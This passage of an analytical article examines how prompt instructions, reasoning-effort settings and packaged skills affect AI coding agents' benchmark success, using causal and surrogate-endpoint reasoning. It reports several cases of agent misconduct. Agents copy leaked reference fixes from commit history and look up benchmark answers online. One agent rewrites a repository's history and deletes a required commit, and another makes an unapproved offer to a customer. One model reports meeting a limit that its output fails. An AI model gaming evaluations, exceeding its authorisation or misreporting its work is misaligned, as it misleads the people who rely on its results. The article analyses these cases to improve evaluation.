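If the interval for the instruction's effect includes zero, the interval for the behaviour's effect will too, since dividing by the share of runs that changed adds no evidence. Dividing also makes the estimate much less precise when few runs change. Gemini has the narrowest of the four intervals for the instruction but the widest for the behaviour.

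Comparing the instructed runs that obeyed with those that didn't can mislead, because a model may disobey more often on hard tasks. Kimi seems to have done so. With the standard prompt, it had solved 68% of the tasks on which it later stopped writing test files, but only 53% of those on which it wrote them both times. In its instructed runs, Kimi solved 64% of the tasks on which it wrote no test file and 52% of those on which it wrote one. Leaving out test files therefore appears to help by 12 points, although the experiment suggests the opposite. In DeepSeek's instructed runs, leaving them out appears to hurt, with success on 57% of tasks without a test file and 63% with one.

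Someone deciding whether to add a line to an instruction file needs to know the effect of giving the instruction. The effect of the behaviour it asks for is more useful to someone who wants to know why the instruction works, or who could build the behaviour into the harness so that it happens in every run.

### How an instruction can act by other routes

The calculation depends on four assumptions. *An introduction to instrumental variable assumptions, validation and estimation* sets out the first three, and *Instrumental variables for implementation science* adds the last. For an agent, they are:

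- The instruction changes the behaviour, which the manipulation check tests.
- The arms are alike in every other respect.
- The instruction affects the result only through that behaviour.
- The instruction never pushes a run in the opposite direction, for example by prompting an agent to write test files when told not to.

Chen and colleagues' experiment easily meets the first assumption. It doesn't fully meet the second, because the standard-prompt runs came from the leaderboard. The last assumption looks reasonable, since at most five tasks per model switched in the wrong direction, and those switches may be due to chance.

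The third assumption is the hardest to defend. The revised prompt for Kimi and DeepSeek also banned new scripts and removed the standard advice to test edge cases. The researchers identified test files by their names, so a script called `check_dates.py` would not count as one, but an agent without it could still miss a correct fix. The models may also have run the project's existing tests less often. An agent that cut its test files from five to one would count as unchanged.

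DeepSeek's results hint that the instructions may have helped in ways other than by prompting more tests. On 54 tasks it wrote no test file with either prompt, so by this measure its behaviour was the same. Yet it solved 11 of those tasks only with the added instructions and 3 only with the standard prompt. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the gain, because DeepSeek had solved only 41% of these tasks with the standard prompt, compared with 60% overall. Some of those standard-prompt runs may have failed before they got to writing a test.

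A vague instruction such as "be thorough" can't meet the third assumption because it may change how much the agent reads, plans, tests and rewrites. Dividing the change in the outcome by the change in any one of these would attribute the effects of the others to it.

Mediation analysis splits an effect into the part that passes through a behaviour and the part that doesn't. One common approach compares the arms among runs with the same behaviour and attributes any remaining difference to other routes. This can give a badly wrong answer even when the experimenter assigns the instruction at random. In the invented example, busy runs succeed 42% of the time without the instruction and 60% with it. The instruction seems to add 18 points by some other route, although the example was built so that it works only through testing. The gap appears because the busy runs with the instruction include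 many more easy tasks.

It is safer to ask how much the answer would change if other routes mattered. For Kimi,

−2.6 = 0.674 × (effect of stopping) + (effect by other routes).

One equation can't determine two unknowns, but a guess about one gives a value for the other. If losing the advice about edge cases lowered the result by 1 point by itself, the effect of stopping would be −1.6 / 0.674, or about −2.4 points. If the other changes in the prompt helped by 1 point, it would be −5.3 points. Each point of change that comes from something other than stopping moves the estimate by about 1.5 points.

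An experimenter can learn more by controlling the behaviour through the harness. For example, in both arms, the harness could run the full test suite after the agent's last edit and return the results. If the instruction "run the full test suite before you finish" still made a difference, its effect would have to come from something other than that final test run. Comparing the harness with and without the automatic test run would measure the value of the tests themselves, including on tasks where the agent would have ignored the instruction.

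### When a process measure can stand in for the outcome

If a change in the process reliably indicated a change in the outcome, a few dozen runs would often be enough to judge an instruction. Medical researchers have long used such substitutes for outcomes, which they call surrogate endpoints. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as a well-accepted example. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials had amply shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes. Researchers testing a new blood-pressure drug therefore only had to show that it lowered blood pressure.

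*Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, describes a formal criterion that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate must both predict the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. If the treatment is an instruction and the surrogate is a count of test runs, the second condition means that agent runs with the same count succeed equally often with and without the instruction.

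The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning that a treatment can change what it targets and still worsen the outcome. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress those beats. The trial took patients in whom the drugs had already been shown to suppress the beats, the equivalent of passing a manipulation check, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch reports the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, which more than doubled the death rate. After an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

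*Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that even when a surrogate meets Prentice's criterion, a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome (the "surrogate paradox") unless further conditions hold. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trial plans, calls the criterion important in concept but of limited use in practice.

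For GPT-5.2, writing a test file is not a good proxy for solving the task. The instruction made the model write one in nearly every run, but the success rate did not change. Counting only the test files would have suggested a large improvement.

A measure closer to the result might do better, but how much better depends on the task. When the stronger agents in Fuchs and colleagues' study came across the right GitHub item, they chose it 87% to 91% of the time. In 70% to 92% of their failures, they never came across it. An instruction that helped agents come across the item more often would therefore probably raise their success rate, unless it also turned up so many wrong candidates that they overlooked the right one.

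Finding the right file is a weak sign that an agent will fix a bug. Majgaonkar and colleagues report that even in failed runs, agents identified the faulty files 72% to 81% of the time. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that needed only a small fix but defeated all 19 of their agents. The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10, but it usually fixed a symptom instead of the cause.

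Blood pressure became accepted as a surrogate outcome through trials that also counted heart attacks and strokes. A team could validate a process measure in the same way by testing several instructions of one kind, measuring both the process and the success rate, and checking whether the instructions that changed the process most also raised success most. The result would apply only to similar instructions, agents and tasks, and a new model would be a reason to check again.

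Until then, a process measure is more useful for ruling an instruction out. If "run the full test suite before you finish" doesn't increase the number of full test runs in a small trial, a large and expensive test of its effect on success is hard to justify. This reasoning assumes what the SPIRIT-Surrogate guideline calls causal necessity, meaning that the treatment can affect the outcome only if it affects the surrogate. That assumption is plausible for an instruction about running tests, but not for one that supplies a fact, such as the project's date format.

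## What higher effort settings change

Telling an agent to "be thorough" is meant to make it do more work, but it also adds text to the prompt and sometimes adds requirements to the task. If the success rate doesn't change, the extra work may have been useless, or the added text may have cancelled its benefit. Raising the effort setting largely avoids this ambiguity, because the agent works more while the task and the user's wording stay the same.

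The comparison is cleaner, but *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers build the effort setting in different ways. One model, gpt-oss, learned to follow an effort keyword in its system prompt. Another, Kimi K3, was penalised in training for exceeding a token budget. "High" therefore needn't mean the same thing in both models, and such training doesn't guarantee that a higher level does better on any particular task.

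### Eight models at several effort levels

Sun and colleagues ran eight models at three to five effort settings each, with the same tasks, prompts and harness at every setting. The models only had to write answers for AIME 2026 (30 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), but they worked as agents on Terminal-Bench (89 command-line tasks) and a sample of 44 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Each agent task was run only once per setting to limit the cost.

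Success usually rose with effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-luna solved 49.4% of tasks at the low setting and 70.8% at "xhigh", the highest setting tested for it. GPT-5.6-sol also did better at xhigh than at low, but worse than at high. At xhigh it solved five tasks it had failed at high and failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89.

That fall is no evidence that xhigh is worse, because thirteen fair coin tosses would split five to eight or more unevenly 58% of the time. According to a footnote in the paper, such reversals occur at rates comparable to chance.

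Even with repeated runs, a task can appear lost by chance. Sun and colleagues also analysed published runs on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks, with four runs per task at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained seven tasks and lost 12 from high to xhigh effort. But if an agent solves a task 20% of the time at both settings, it has a 59% chance of at least one success in four runs and a 41% chance of none, so the task would count as lost about 24% of the time by chance alone.

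### Costs and checking when the result stays the same

To measure what extra effort costs when it isn't needed, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every setting. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the effort from low to xhigh increased GPT-5.6-sol's average cost on these tasks 4.54-fold, from $0.27 to $1.24. Input tokens account for nearly half of the increase. The average run grew from 14.7 model calls to 28.4, and the model rereads the history on each call. On Terminal-Bench, the same model's cost rose 2.51-fold.

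Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On the tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6-luna cost 4.58 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, and made 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

These figures show the cost of extra effort on easy tasks, where success rates have no room to rise, so they can't show that extra effort is wasted in general. A user who doesn't know which tasks are easy has to pay for extra effort on all of them to get any gain there is on the hard ones. A successful run also doesn't show whether a lower-effort run would have succeeded. Economists call something whose value buyers can't judge even after using it a "credence good", and the paper applies the term to reasoning effort.

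Agents also checked their work more at higher effort. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the steps of runs on 30 tasks from each agent benchmark, and the researchers counted a step as checking if the agent was planning a check, running one, or confirming that a result matched what it expected. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked more at the higher setting, on tasks they passed at both settings as well as on tasks they failed at both. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's average rose from 6.6 to 12.3 checking steps on tasks it passed at both settings, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

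More checking can evidently leave the result unchanged. But this comparison excludes the tasks that a model failed at low effort and passed at high effort, where any benefit from checking would appear.

Two Terminal-Bench runs show that an agent can check its work a lot and still fail. In one, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort setting reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the benchmark's check of that limit. In the other, GLM-5.2 checked more at maximum effort but also rewrote a repository's history, which removed a commit it had to preserve. Both models passed the same tasks at lower effort.

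### A gain that came from copied answers

SWE-Bench Pro uses bugs that developers have already fixed, and its original task environments include the repository's history, which can contain the fix. On 44 tasks, GPT-5.6-sol read the commit with the reference fix 15.9% of the time at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. Its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. Because the agent also read the fix more often, the higher success rate may not mean that it got better at fixing bugs.

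Sun and colleagues then removed the history and limited network access to approved package registries. After these changes, GPT-5.6-sol solved 59.1% of the tasks at both low and xhigh effort. It still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the network restrictions blocked these attempts.

One task in the original environment shows what the extra work was. With reasoning off, the agent fixed the bug from the issue text and the code in 15 calls, for $0.19. At xhigh, it did the same work, then searched the commit history, found the developers' fix and overwrote its own file with it. It then ran the tests from that commit and confirmed that its file matched the developers' version byte for byte. Both runs passed, but the xhigh run took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

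The table compares each model's lowest reasoning setting with its highest tested one, using the published success rates.

| Model | Original environment | Corrected environment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 38.6% → 84.1% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.8% → 72.7% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.4% → 77.3% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% → 79.5% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9% → 70.5% | 54.5% → 43.2% |
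| Inkling | 18.2% → 65.9% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% → 93.2% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1% → 84.1% | 54.5% → 72.7% |

Averaged over the eight models, the gain from higher effort shrinks from about 26 points to about 8. With only 44 tasks, each model's gain is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way, assuming a fifth of the tasks have different results at the two effort settings. Most of the changes for individual models in the right-hand column could therefore be chance.

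The corrected figures may slightly understate how well high effort performs. The network limits could also block legitimate lookups, such as reading documentation. The benchmark counts a passing run as a failure if it costs more than $5, and high-effort runs are more likely to exceed that limit. But neither problem would explain why GPT-5.6-sol at xhigh solved eight tasks in the original environment that it didn't solve in the corrected one, while there were no tasks it solved only in the corrected one.

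A leaked fix can bias a comparison even if both arms have access to it, because the arm that searches more finds it more often. The resulting patch works and passes the hidden tests, but the agent has shown only that it can find an existing fix, which doesn't help a developer whose bug nobody has fixed yet. An instruction such as "explore the repository thoroughly" could produce the same false gain. Removing later commits before the first run prevents this, and searching the trajectories for reads of the reference fix will show whether it happened anyway.

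Agents can also find answers outside the task environment. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes eight cases in which agents found the answers to a web-research benchmark online, either in the published dataset or in a paper.

### Benchmarks on which effort helped

The strongest recent evidence that higher effort helps comes from *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026). An agent spends a simulated workday in an office job, with other models playing its colleagues. The agent passes only if it meets every requirement, such as not offering an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager has agreed. Nine models attempted each of the benchmark's 100 tasks three times at each of two effort settings.

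| Model | Reasoning tokens per run | Model turns per run | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 751 → 42,737 | 16 → 47 | +26.3 points |
| Astra 6.2 | 6 → 9,637 | 22 → 53 | +13.5 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2,571 → 71,745 | 18 → 67 | +8.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3,909 → 25,528 | 18 → 35 | +8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11,101 → 41,299 | 36 → 37 | +7.3 |
| Astra 6 | 112 → 20,540 | 34 → 66 | +6.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 | 1,848 → 11,124 | 19 → 34 | +4.3 |
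| DeepSeek 4.1 | 11,666 → 25,676 | 37 → 44 | +1.7 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 2,545 → 7,216 | 29 → 37 | +1.7 |

Only the gains for Opus 5.5 and Astra 6.2 are significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other seven models may well have improved too. All nine showed gains, which would happen by chance only about once in 512 experiments if effort made no difference to any of the nine.

Across the nine models, higher effort cut failures to take required actions by 30%, but cut failures to avoid forbidden ones by only 10%. The evidence for this difference is borderline. The improvement was 2.6 percentage points larger for required actions, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.0, and a task-by-task version of the test gave a p-value of 0.052.

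A second benchmark showed smaller gains and one loss. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Wu, Pappu and colleagues put a model on a small team where a scripted teammate causes a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut. They ran six models at both the lightest setting and high effort, and scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone.

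| Model | Score out of 100 | Cost at high effort | Tasks better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6 → 82.2 | 3.3× | 41 / 22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.5 → 79.4 | 4.3× | 27 / 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.5 → 78.7 | 4.4× | 33 / 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.0 → 76.8 | 4.8× | 36 / 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.2 → 67.9 | 2.9× | 40 / 29 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 59.9 → 56.1 | 1.0× | 18 / 36 |

The paper reports five of these changes as significant, including Kimi's fall, but it doesn't correct for running six tests. With Holm's correction, only GPT-6.1 Sol's gain would remain significant. The overall pattern is better supported than any single change, since 195 task results improved and 127 got worse.

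Kimi's pass rate fell most, from 52% to 27%, on tasks that require the agent to notice work that nobody has asked it to do. At high effort, it wrote 26% more tokens on these tasks but made fewer tool calls, 54 per run instead of 89. It read less of the team's shared files, which plausibly explains why it missed the problem. Someone who checked only the token count would have concluded that the setting made Kimi work harder, and would not have seen that it explored less.

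On negotiation tasks, all six models scored lower at high effort because they gave in to a pushy teammate more often. Their deals may not have been worse, though. The scoring rule gives partial credit for standing firm without reaching the best deal. But in runs at the lightest setting, agreements reached after giving in kept 93% of the best possible joint value, about the same as those reached by standing firm.

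### Why the results differ

Older results were less favourable to higher effort. Kapoor and colleagues found that it brought no improvement in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark. Their abstract describes this as effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference and each combination had an even chance of improving, 21 or more would fail to improve about 20% of the time. The result is now mainly of historical interest. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini, and "high" for the Claude models meant a reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens. Opus 5.5 used ten times as many on an average CoworkerBench run.

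One clear difference among the 2026 results is how much room there was to improve. The table gives success rates at low and xhigh effort for two models that Sun and colleagues tested. In the DeepSWE figures, a model that fails its first attempt gets a second at the same setting.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 75.7% → 96.7% | 96.7% → 99.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.8% → 90.0% | 91.0% → 93.1% |
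| Terminal-Bench | 49.4% → 70.8% | 76.4% → 82.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 47.7% → 56.8% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| DeepSWE, up to two attempts | 2.8% → 70.6% | 59.6% → 79.9% |

GPT-5.6-luna started lower and gained more on every benchmark. CoworkerBench also left plenty of room for improvement, because it includes only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. In the teammate benchmark, by contrast, scores for resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct were already near the maximum and changed by at most 0.6 points on average.

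A model with plenty of room to improve can still gain little from higher effort. On CoworkerBench, DeepSeek 4.1 passed only 16.0% of runs at low effort and gained 1.7 points with higher effort. It already used 11,666 reasoning tokens per run at low effort, and its highest setting only doubled that, whereas Opus 5.5 used 57 times as many at its highest setting as at low. Barres and colleagues report that the models whose reasoning grew most tended to gain most. A small effect may therefore mean only that the setting barely changed how much the model reasoned, so a comparison of effort settings also needs a manipulation check.

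However, the amount of reasoning doesn't explain differences between models. Astra 6.2 at low effort used an average of six reasoning tokens per run and passed 55.1% of the time, while Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort used 41,299 tokens and passed 55.3% of the time.

Higher effort may also help more on longer tasks, since they give an agent more chances to make mistakes and recover from them. GPT-5.6-sol started at about 59% on both coding benchmarks in the table, but gained 20 points on DeepSWE and none on corrected SWE-Bench Pro. This is weak evidence for an effect of length, because the SWE-Bench Pro sample is small, the DeepSWE figures allow two attempts, and the tasks differ in other ways. None of these studies varied length while holding difficulty fixed.

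Higher effort settings can also raise success without improving the agent's method. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tools with meaningless names and reassigns some of the names partway through. An agent that remembers what each tool did could work out the new names from a few calls. Higher reasoning modes raised completion rates, but they did so by making agents search more exhaustively, which used many more tokens. Such gains depend on having enough budget to keep searching.

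### Escalating only after a failed check

If high effort helps on some tasks and wastes money on others, one option is to use it only after a low-effort run fails. Sun and colleagues call this "naïve laddering". The agent first attempts the task at the lowest reasoning setting, and an external check tests the result. If the attempt fails the check, the agent starts over at the highest setting.

The following results were calculated from existing runs. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% with xhigh effort on every task to 88.6% with escalation, and its cost fell by 17.4%. On corrected SWE-Bench Pro, the median cost saving across the eight models was 15.5%.

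The paper emphasises that escalation never solved fewer tasks than the highest setting alone. The calculation guarantees this result because it counts a task as solved if either run solved it, so the total includes every success at the highest setting. Escalation could either raise or lower the cost, and on Terminal-Bench it raised the cost for four of the eight models, by 88% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

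Escalation also gets two attempts at a task, whereas the fixed setting gets one. A fairer comparison gives every policy a second attempt after a failure. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6-sol then solved 59.6% of tasks with two low-effort attempts (at an average cost of $1.69), 76.8% with low followed by xhigh ($3.80), and 79.9% with two at xhigh ($6.04). Escalation's success rate was about three percentage points lower than that of two xhigh attempts, and it cost over a third less.

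Whether escalating failed tasks from low to high effort saves money depends on how often the low-effort run succeeds. Suppose a low-effort run costs $0.50 and a high-effort run costs $2.00. If low-effort runs solve 60% of tasks, escalation costs $0.50 + 0.4 × $2.00 = $1.30 per task. If they solve only 20%, it costs $0.50 + 0.8 × $2.00 = $2.10, which is more than running every task at high effort. The actual cost may be higher because the tasks that need a second attempt tend to be the expensive ones.

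The method depends on checking the low-effort run's result accurately. Sun and colleagues used the benchmarks' own grading, which a developer with a new bug doesn't have. A project's existing tests catch only the faults they cover. If the low-effort run fails on 40% of tasks and the check wrongly accepts a quarter of those failures, 10% of all tasks end with a wrong result and no second attempt. A check that wrongly rejects good work triggers unnecessary, expensive runs.

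The second attempt must also be able to start fresh. This is easy when the first attempt only changed code, because the harness can discard the change, but harder when the agent has already emailed a customer. In one CoworkerBench run, an agent offered an advertiser a slot without approval and later tried to withdraw the offer, but the message had already arrived.

Sun and colleagues found that letting the model choose its own setting from the task description had no consistent advantage over choosing at random. Where no reliable check exists, a team is therefore left to pick one setting for each kind of task by comparing settings beforehand on a sample of tasks whose results it can check.

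## When instructions do raise success

Higher effort makes an agent do more of what it would have done anyway. An instruction can also supply something the agent lacks, such as a fact it can't look up or a step it tends to skip. The best evidence that supplying what's missing raises success comes from tests of packaged skills.

### Curated skills on specialist tasks

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each combination attempted each task three times without skills and three times with skills that people had selected for that task. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The 16.2-point gain that people still often quote comes from an earlier version of the paper.

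The gain is too large and consistent to be due to chance, but the choice of tasks and skills made a large gain more likely. Reviewers tried candidate tasks with and without skills, rejected those on which skills made no measurable difference, and kept 87 of 400 submissions. They also used only skills from the top quarter on a quality rubric. These averaged 10.1 points out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The result therefore shows how much good skills help on tasks where skills matter, and a team using a typical skill for everyday work will probably gain less.

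Ten tasks account for nearly half of the total gain. Their pass rates rose by 67 percentage points on average, and one went from 1.9% to 94.4%. Thirteen tasks did worse with skills, though none by more than 7.4 points.

The skills for those ten tasks mostly contained specifics that an agent would struggle to work out:

- scripts with default settings that work
- the right data source and its quirks
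- the file format that the tests require
- properties that an algorithm must preserve.

Little of this is advice about how to work, and some of it, such as a script, is a tool rather than an instruction. The 16.6 points are therefore poor evidence that a line such as "be thorough" would raise success, because that line contains none of this material.

Longer skills helped less. Tasks with compact or standard-length skills gained 19.0 and 21.5 points, while tasks with comprehensive documentation gained 0.7. These were different tasks, so length may not be the cause, but Arman and Molybog saw a similar decline with longer descriptions of the same tasks. Li and colleagues did not test irrelevant text of equal length, and they acknowledge that some of the gain could come from the added context. Irrelevant text is very unlikely to raise a task's success rate from 1.9% to 94.4%, so the missing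 control casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence.

Even a skill that helps may go largely unused. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) split the SkillsBench skills into separate instructions and found that, on average, only 39% to 46% of them applied to anything the agent did. They then emphasised the instructions that agents had broken in failed runs and reran those tasks three times each. The agents recovered 16.0% of the failed tasks. Some of these might have passed without the emphasis, since a task with a 6% chance of passing on each attempt has a 17% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

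### Skills that models write

If a skill works by adding something the agent lacks, an agent should gain little from a skill it writes for itself before attempting the task. Li and colleagues tested this with three agents. The agent first studied the task and wrote a skill without solving it. The same kind of agent then attempted the task in a fresh session with only that skill.

| Agent | Change with curated skills | Change with self-written skills |
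|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

The trajectories suggest three reasons for the losses. Some agents never found the skill, the writing session sometimes took the place of work that the second session should have done, and some skills stated errors as fact. The first two are problems with the set-up, so these figures probably exaggerate how bad the text was. Still, the figures provide no evidence that a model can replace an expert's knowledge by writing down its own.

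Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, had a model write skills from more information, the records of earlier runs. An agent then used the skills on different tasks from the same benchmark. The researchers tried six versions, combining two forms of skill with three selections of records. On ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of business-support tasks, the best version raised success by 3.8 points from 48.9% (95% interval 1.5 to 6.1). On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, law and consulting, the best version raised it by 1.6 points from 26.6% (0.2 to 3.0). By a rough calculation, the first gain would remain significant after correcting for all 12 comparisons (six versions on two benchmarks), but the second would not.

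On the support tasks, skills written from the same mixture of successful and failed runs did 3.1 points better (1.4 to 4.7) when the writer saw which runs had succeeded. Without outcome labels, neither form of skill clearly beat having no skill on either benchmark. The writer's instructions also changed when the labels were added, so the labels may not explain the whole gain. On APEX-Agents, the labels made no clear difference. A modest gain from outcome labels is still plausible, because they give an agent information it can't get by rereading its own work.

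### Why a second benchmark found almost no gain

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public software engineering skills and found an average gain of 0.3 points. For each skill, a model wrote ten programming tasks that the skill should help with. Four combinations of model and harness then attempted each task once with the skill and once without it, which gave 3,920 pairs of runs.

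| | SkillsBench | SWE-Skills-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Specialists submitted them, and reviewers dropped those on which skills made no difference | A model wrote them from the text of each skill |
| Source of skills | Top quarter by quality score | Leading skills in a public marketplace |
| Score | Share of runs that pass | Average share of checks passed |
| Score without skills | 33.9% | 76.6% |
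| Score with skills | 50.5% | 76.9% |

The choice of models doesn't explain the difference between the two studies, because two models appear in both. GPT-5.4 mini gained 11.5 points on SkillsBench and 0.8 on SWE-Skills-Bench. Kimi K2.6 gained 20.6 points on SkillsBench, but on SWE-Skills-Bench it lost 0.3 in one harness and gained 0.6 in the other. The field the tasks come from explains only part of the difference, since instructions still raised success on the 16 software-engineering tasks in SkillsBench by 11.6 points.

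The higher starting score left less room for improvement. In a third of the pairs, both runs passed every check. But some skills made little difference even when scores had room to rise. Among the skills with no significant effect, 35 had scores below 80% without the skill, and 20 of those scores changed by less than 2 points with it.

The kind of skill matters too. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) took 23 SkillsBench tasks that each come with a single curated skill and replaced that skill with the most relevant of 37,596 public ones. Average success across three agents was 27.5% without a skill, 32.4% with the public skill and 37.7% with the curated one. Each average comes from only 207 runs, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that public skills give about half the benefit of curated ones on these tasks.

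That still leaves a gain of about 5 points from public skills on SkillsBench tasks, compared with 0.3 on SWE-Skills-Bench. The remaining difference probably comes from the tasks. Besides the selection by SkillsBench reviewers, every SWE-Skills-Bench task lists the files to change and the criteria the work must meet, which already gives the agent much of the information a skill could provide. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by removing the criteria and measuring whether the skills then help more.

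### Steps that the agent would have left out

Han and colleagues found no significant effect for 92 of the 98 skills, while four helped and two did harm. These six significant results mean little by themselves, because 98 useless skills could produce up to about five at the 5% level. With only ten tasks per skill, the smallest p-value the test can give is about 0.002, so no skill could have passed a strict correction for 98 tests. A skill without a significant result may also still have a modest effect. The trajectories are more informative than these significance results.

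The largest overall gain came from a skill about Viper, a library that reads a program's configuration settings. The average score rose 17.7 points, from 59.6% to 77.3%, with gains in all four combinations. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, compared with 20 of the 40 without it. The other 20 often wrote their own code for loading settings, which passed the agent's tests but failed the benchmark's. If the skill helped only by making agents use the library, then switching to the library raised scores by 17.7 / 0.5, or about 35 points, in the runs that switched. But the skill also taught agents how to use the library, so that figure overstates the effect of switching.

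A model wrote the Viper tasks from the Viper skill, so the tests may favour Viper over equally good alternatives. But some of the failures were real faults, such as code that didn't compile or settings that overrode one another in the wrong order.

One skill covered Vitest, a tool for running JavaScript tests. The projects' dependencies were not installed, so an agent had to install them before it could run any tests. Without the skill, Codex with GPT-5.4 mini installed them in four of ten runs and submitted code without running the project's test suite in the other six. With the skill, it installed them and ran the tests every time, and its score rose by 41.3 points. The other three combinations already installed them in nine or ten of their ten runs without the skill. Their scores changed by +8.0, +0.6 and −9.5 points, none of them significant.

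An instruction that works by adding a missing step should produce this pattern, with a large gain where the agent would otherwise skip the step and no consistent gain elsewhere. The researchers chose this case after seeing the results, and each arm had only ten runs, so the 41-point gain may be partly luck. The increase from four installations to ten is less likely to be luck.

A skill can also make an agent fail at something it would otherwise have done correctly. One task required four workflow files in the folder `ci/`. Without a skill, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 checks. With a skill whose template named a different folder, it followed the template and failed 14. In the 118 pairs of runs where the skill lowered the score by at least 50 points, the tests reported missing or misplaced files in 39 of the runs with the skill and in none of the runs without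 it.

Cheng and colleagues describe a similar loss on a SkillsBench task about scheduling exams. The task allows any method, but its skills favour integer programming, an exact technique that can take a long time to run. Codex with a DeepSeek model passed all three runs without the skills but ran out of time in all three with them. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills. In one of those runs, its solver process also stopped early, and the agent switched to a simpler method.

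Across all 87 tasks, Cheng and colleagues found gains of 4.6 to 19.5 points in nine combinations of model and harness. These new runs support the SkillsBench result, although the agents with skills were also explicitly asked to use them. On 32 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Chance must account for some of these mixed results. If every combination had a 50% chance of passing a task with or without skills, comparing three runs with skills to three without would show at least one gain and one loss among the nine combinations about 95% of the time.

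Cheng and colleagues also tried choosing skills by whether they support the operations a task needs. One task required cleaning laboratory results with unlabelled units. The public skill ranked most relevant converts between units but requires the original unit, whereas another includes clinical ranges that help identify it. Choosing skills by supported operations raised success by 4.3 to 5.8 percentage points, which is only three or four more successes in 69 runs for each agent. They devised the method after looking at these tasks, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

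### Exploring first and using what turns up

Many agents already explore to some extent before they try to solve a task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) added an "explore first" instruction for one model, gpt-oss-120b. They instructed the agent to get to know its surroundings, including its files and tools, before trying to solve the task.

| Benchmark | Without the instruction | With it | Change |
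|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 40.00% | 41.38% | +1.38 points |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | 40.53% | 42.46% | +1.93 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports) | 46.40% | 50.80% | +4.40 |

The average gain is 2.57 points. If the instruction made no difference, all three changes would still be positive one time in eight. This is encouraging evidence for a small benefit in one model, but it does not establish that another model would get the same benefit.

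On Terminal-Bench, a more demanding prompt that told the agent to investigate every file it discovered raised success to 44.5%. The share of tasks the agent solved at least once in ten attempts rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%. The prompt seems to have made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

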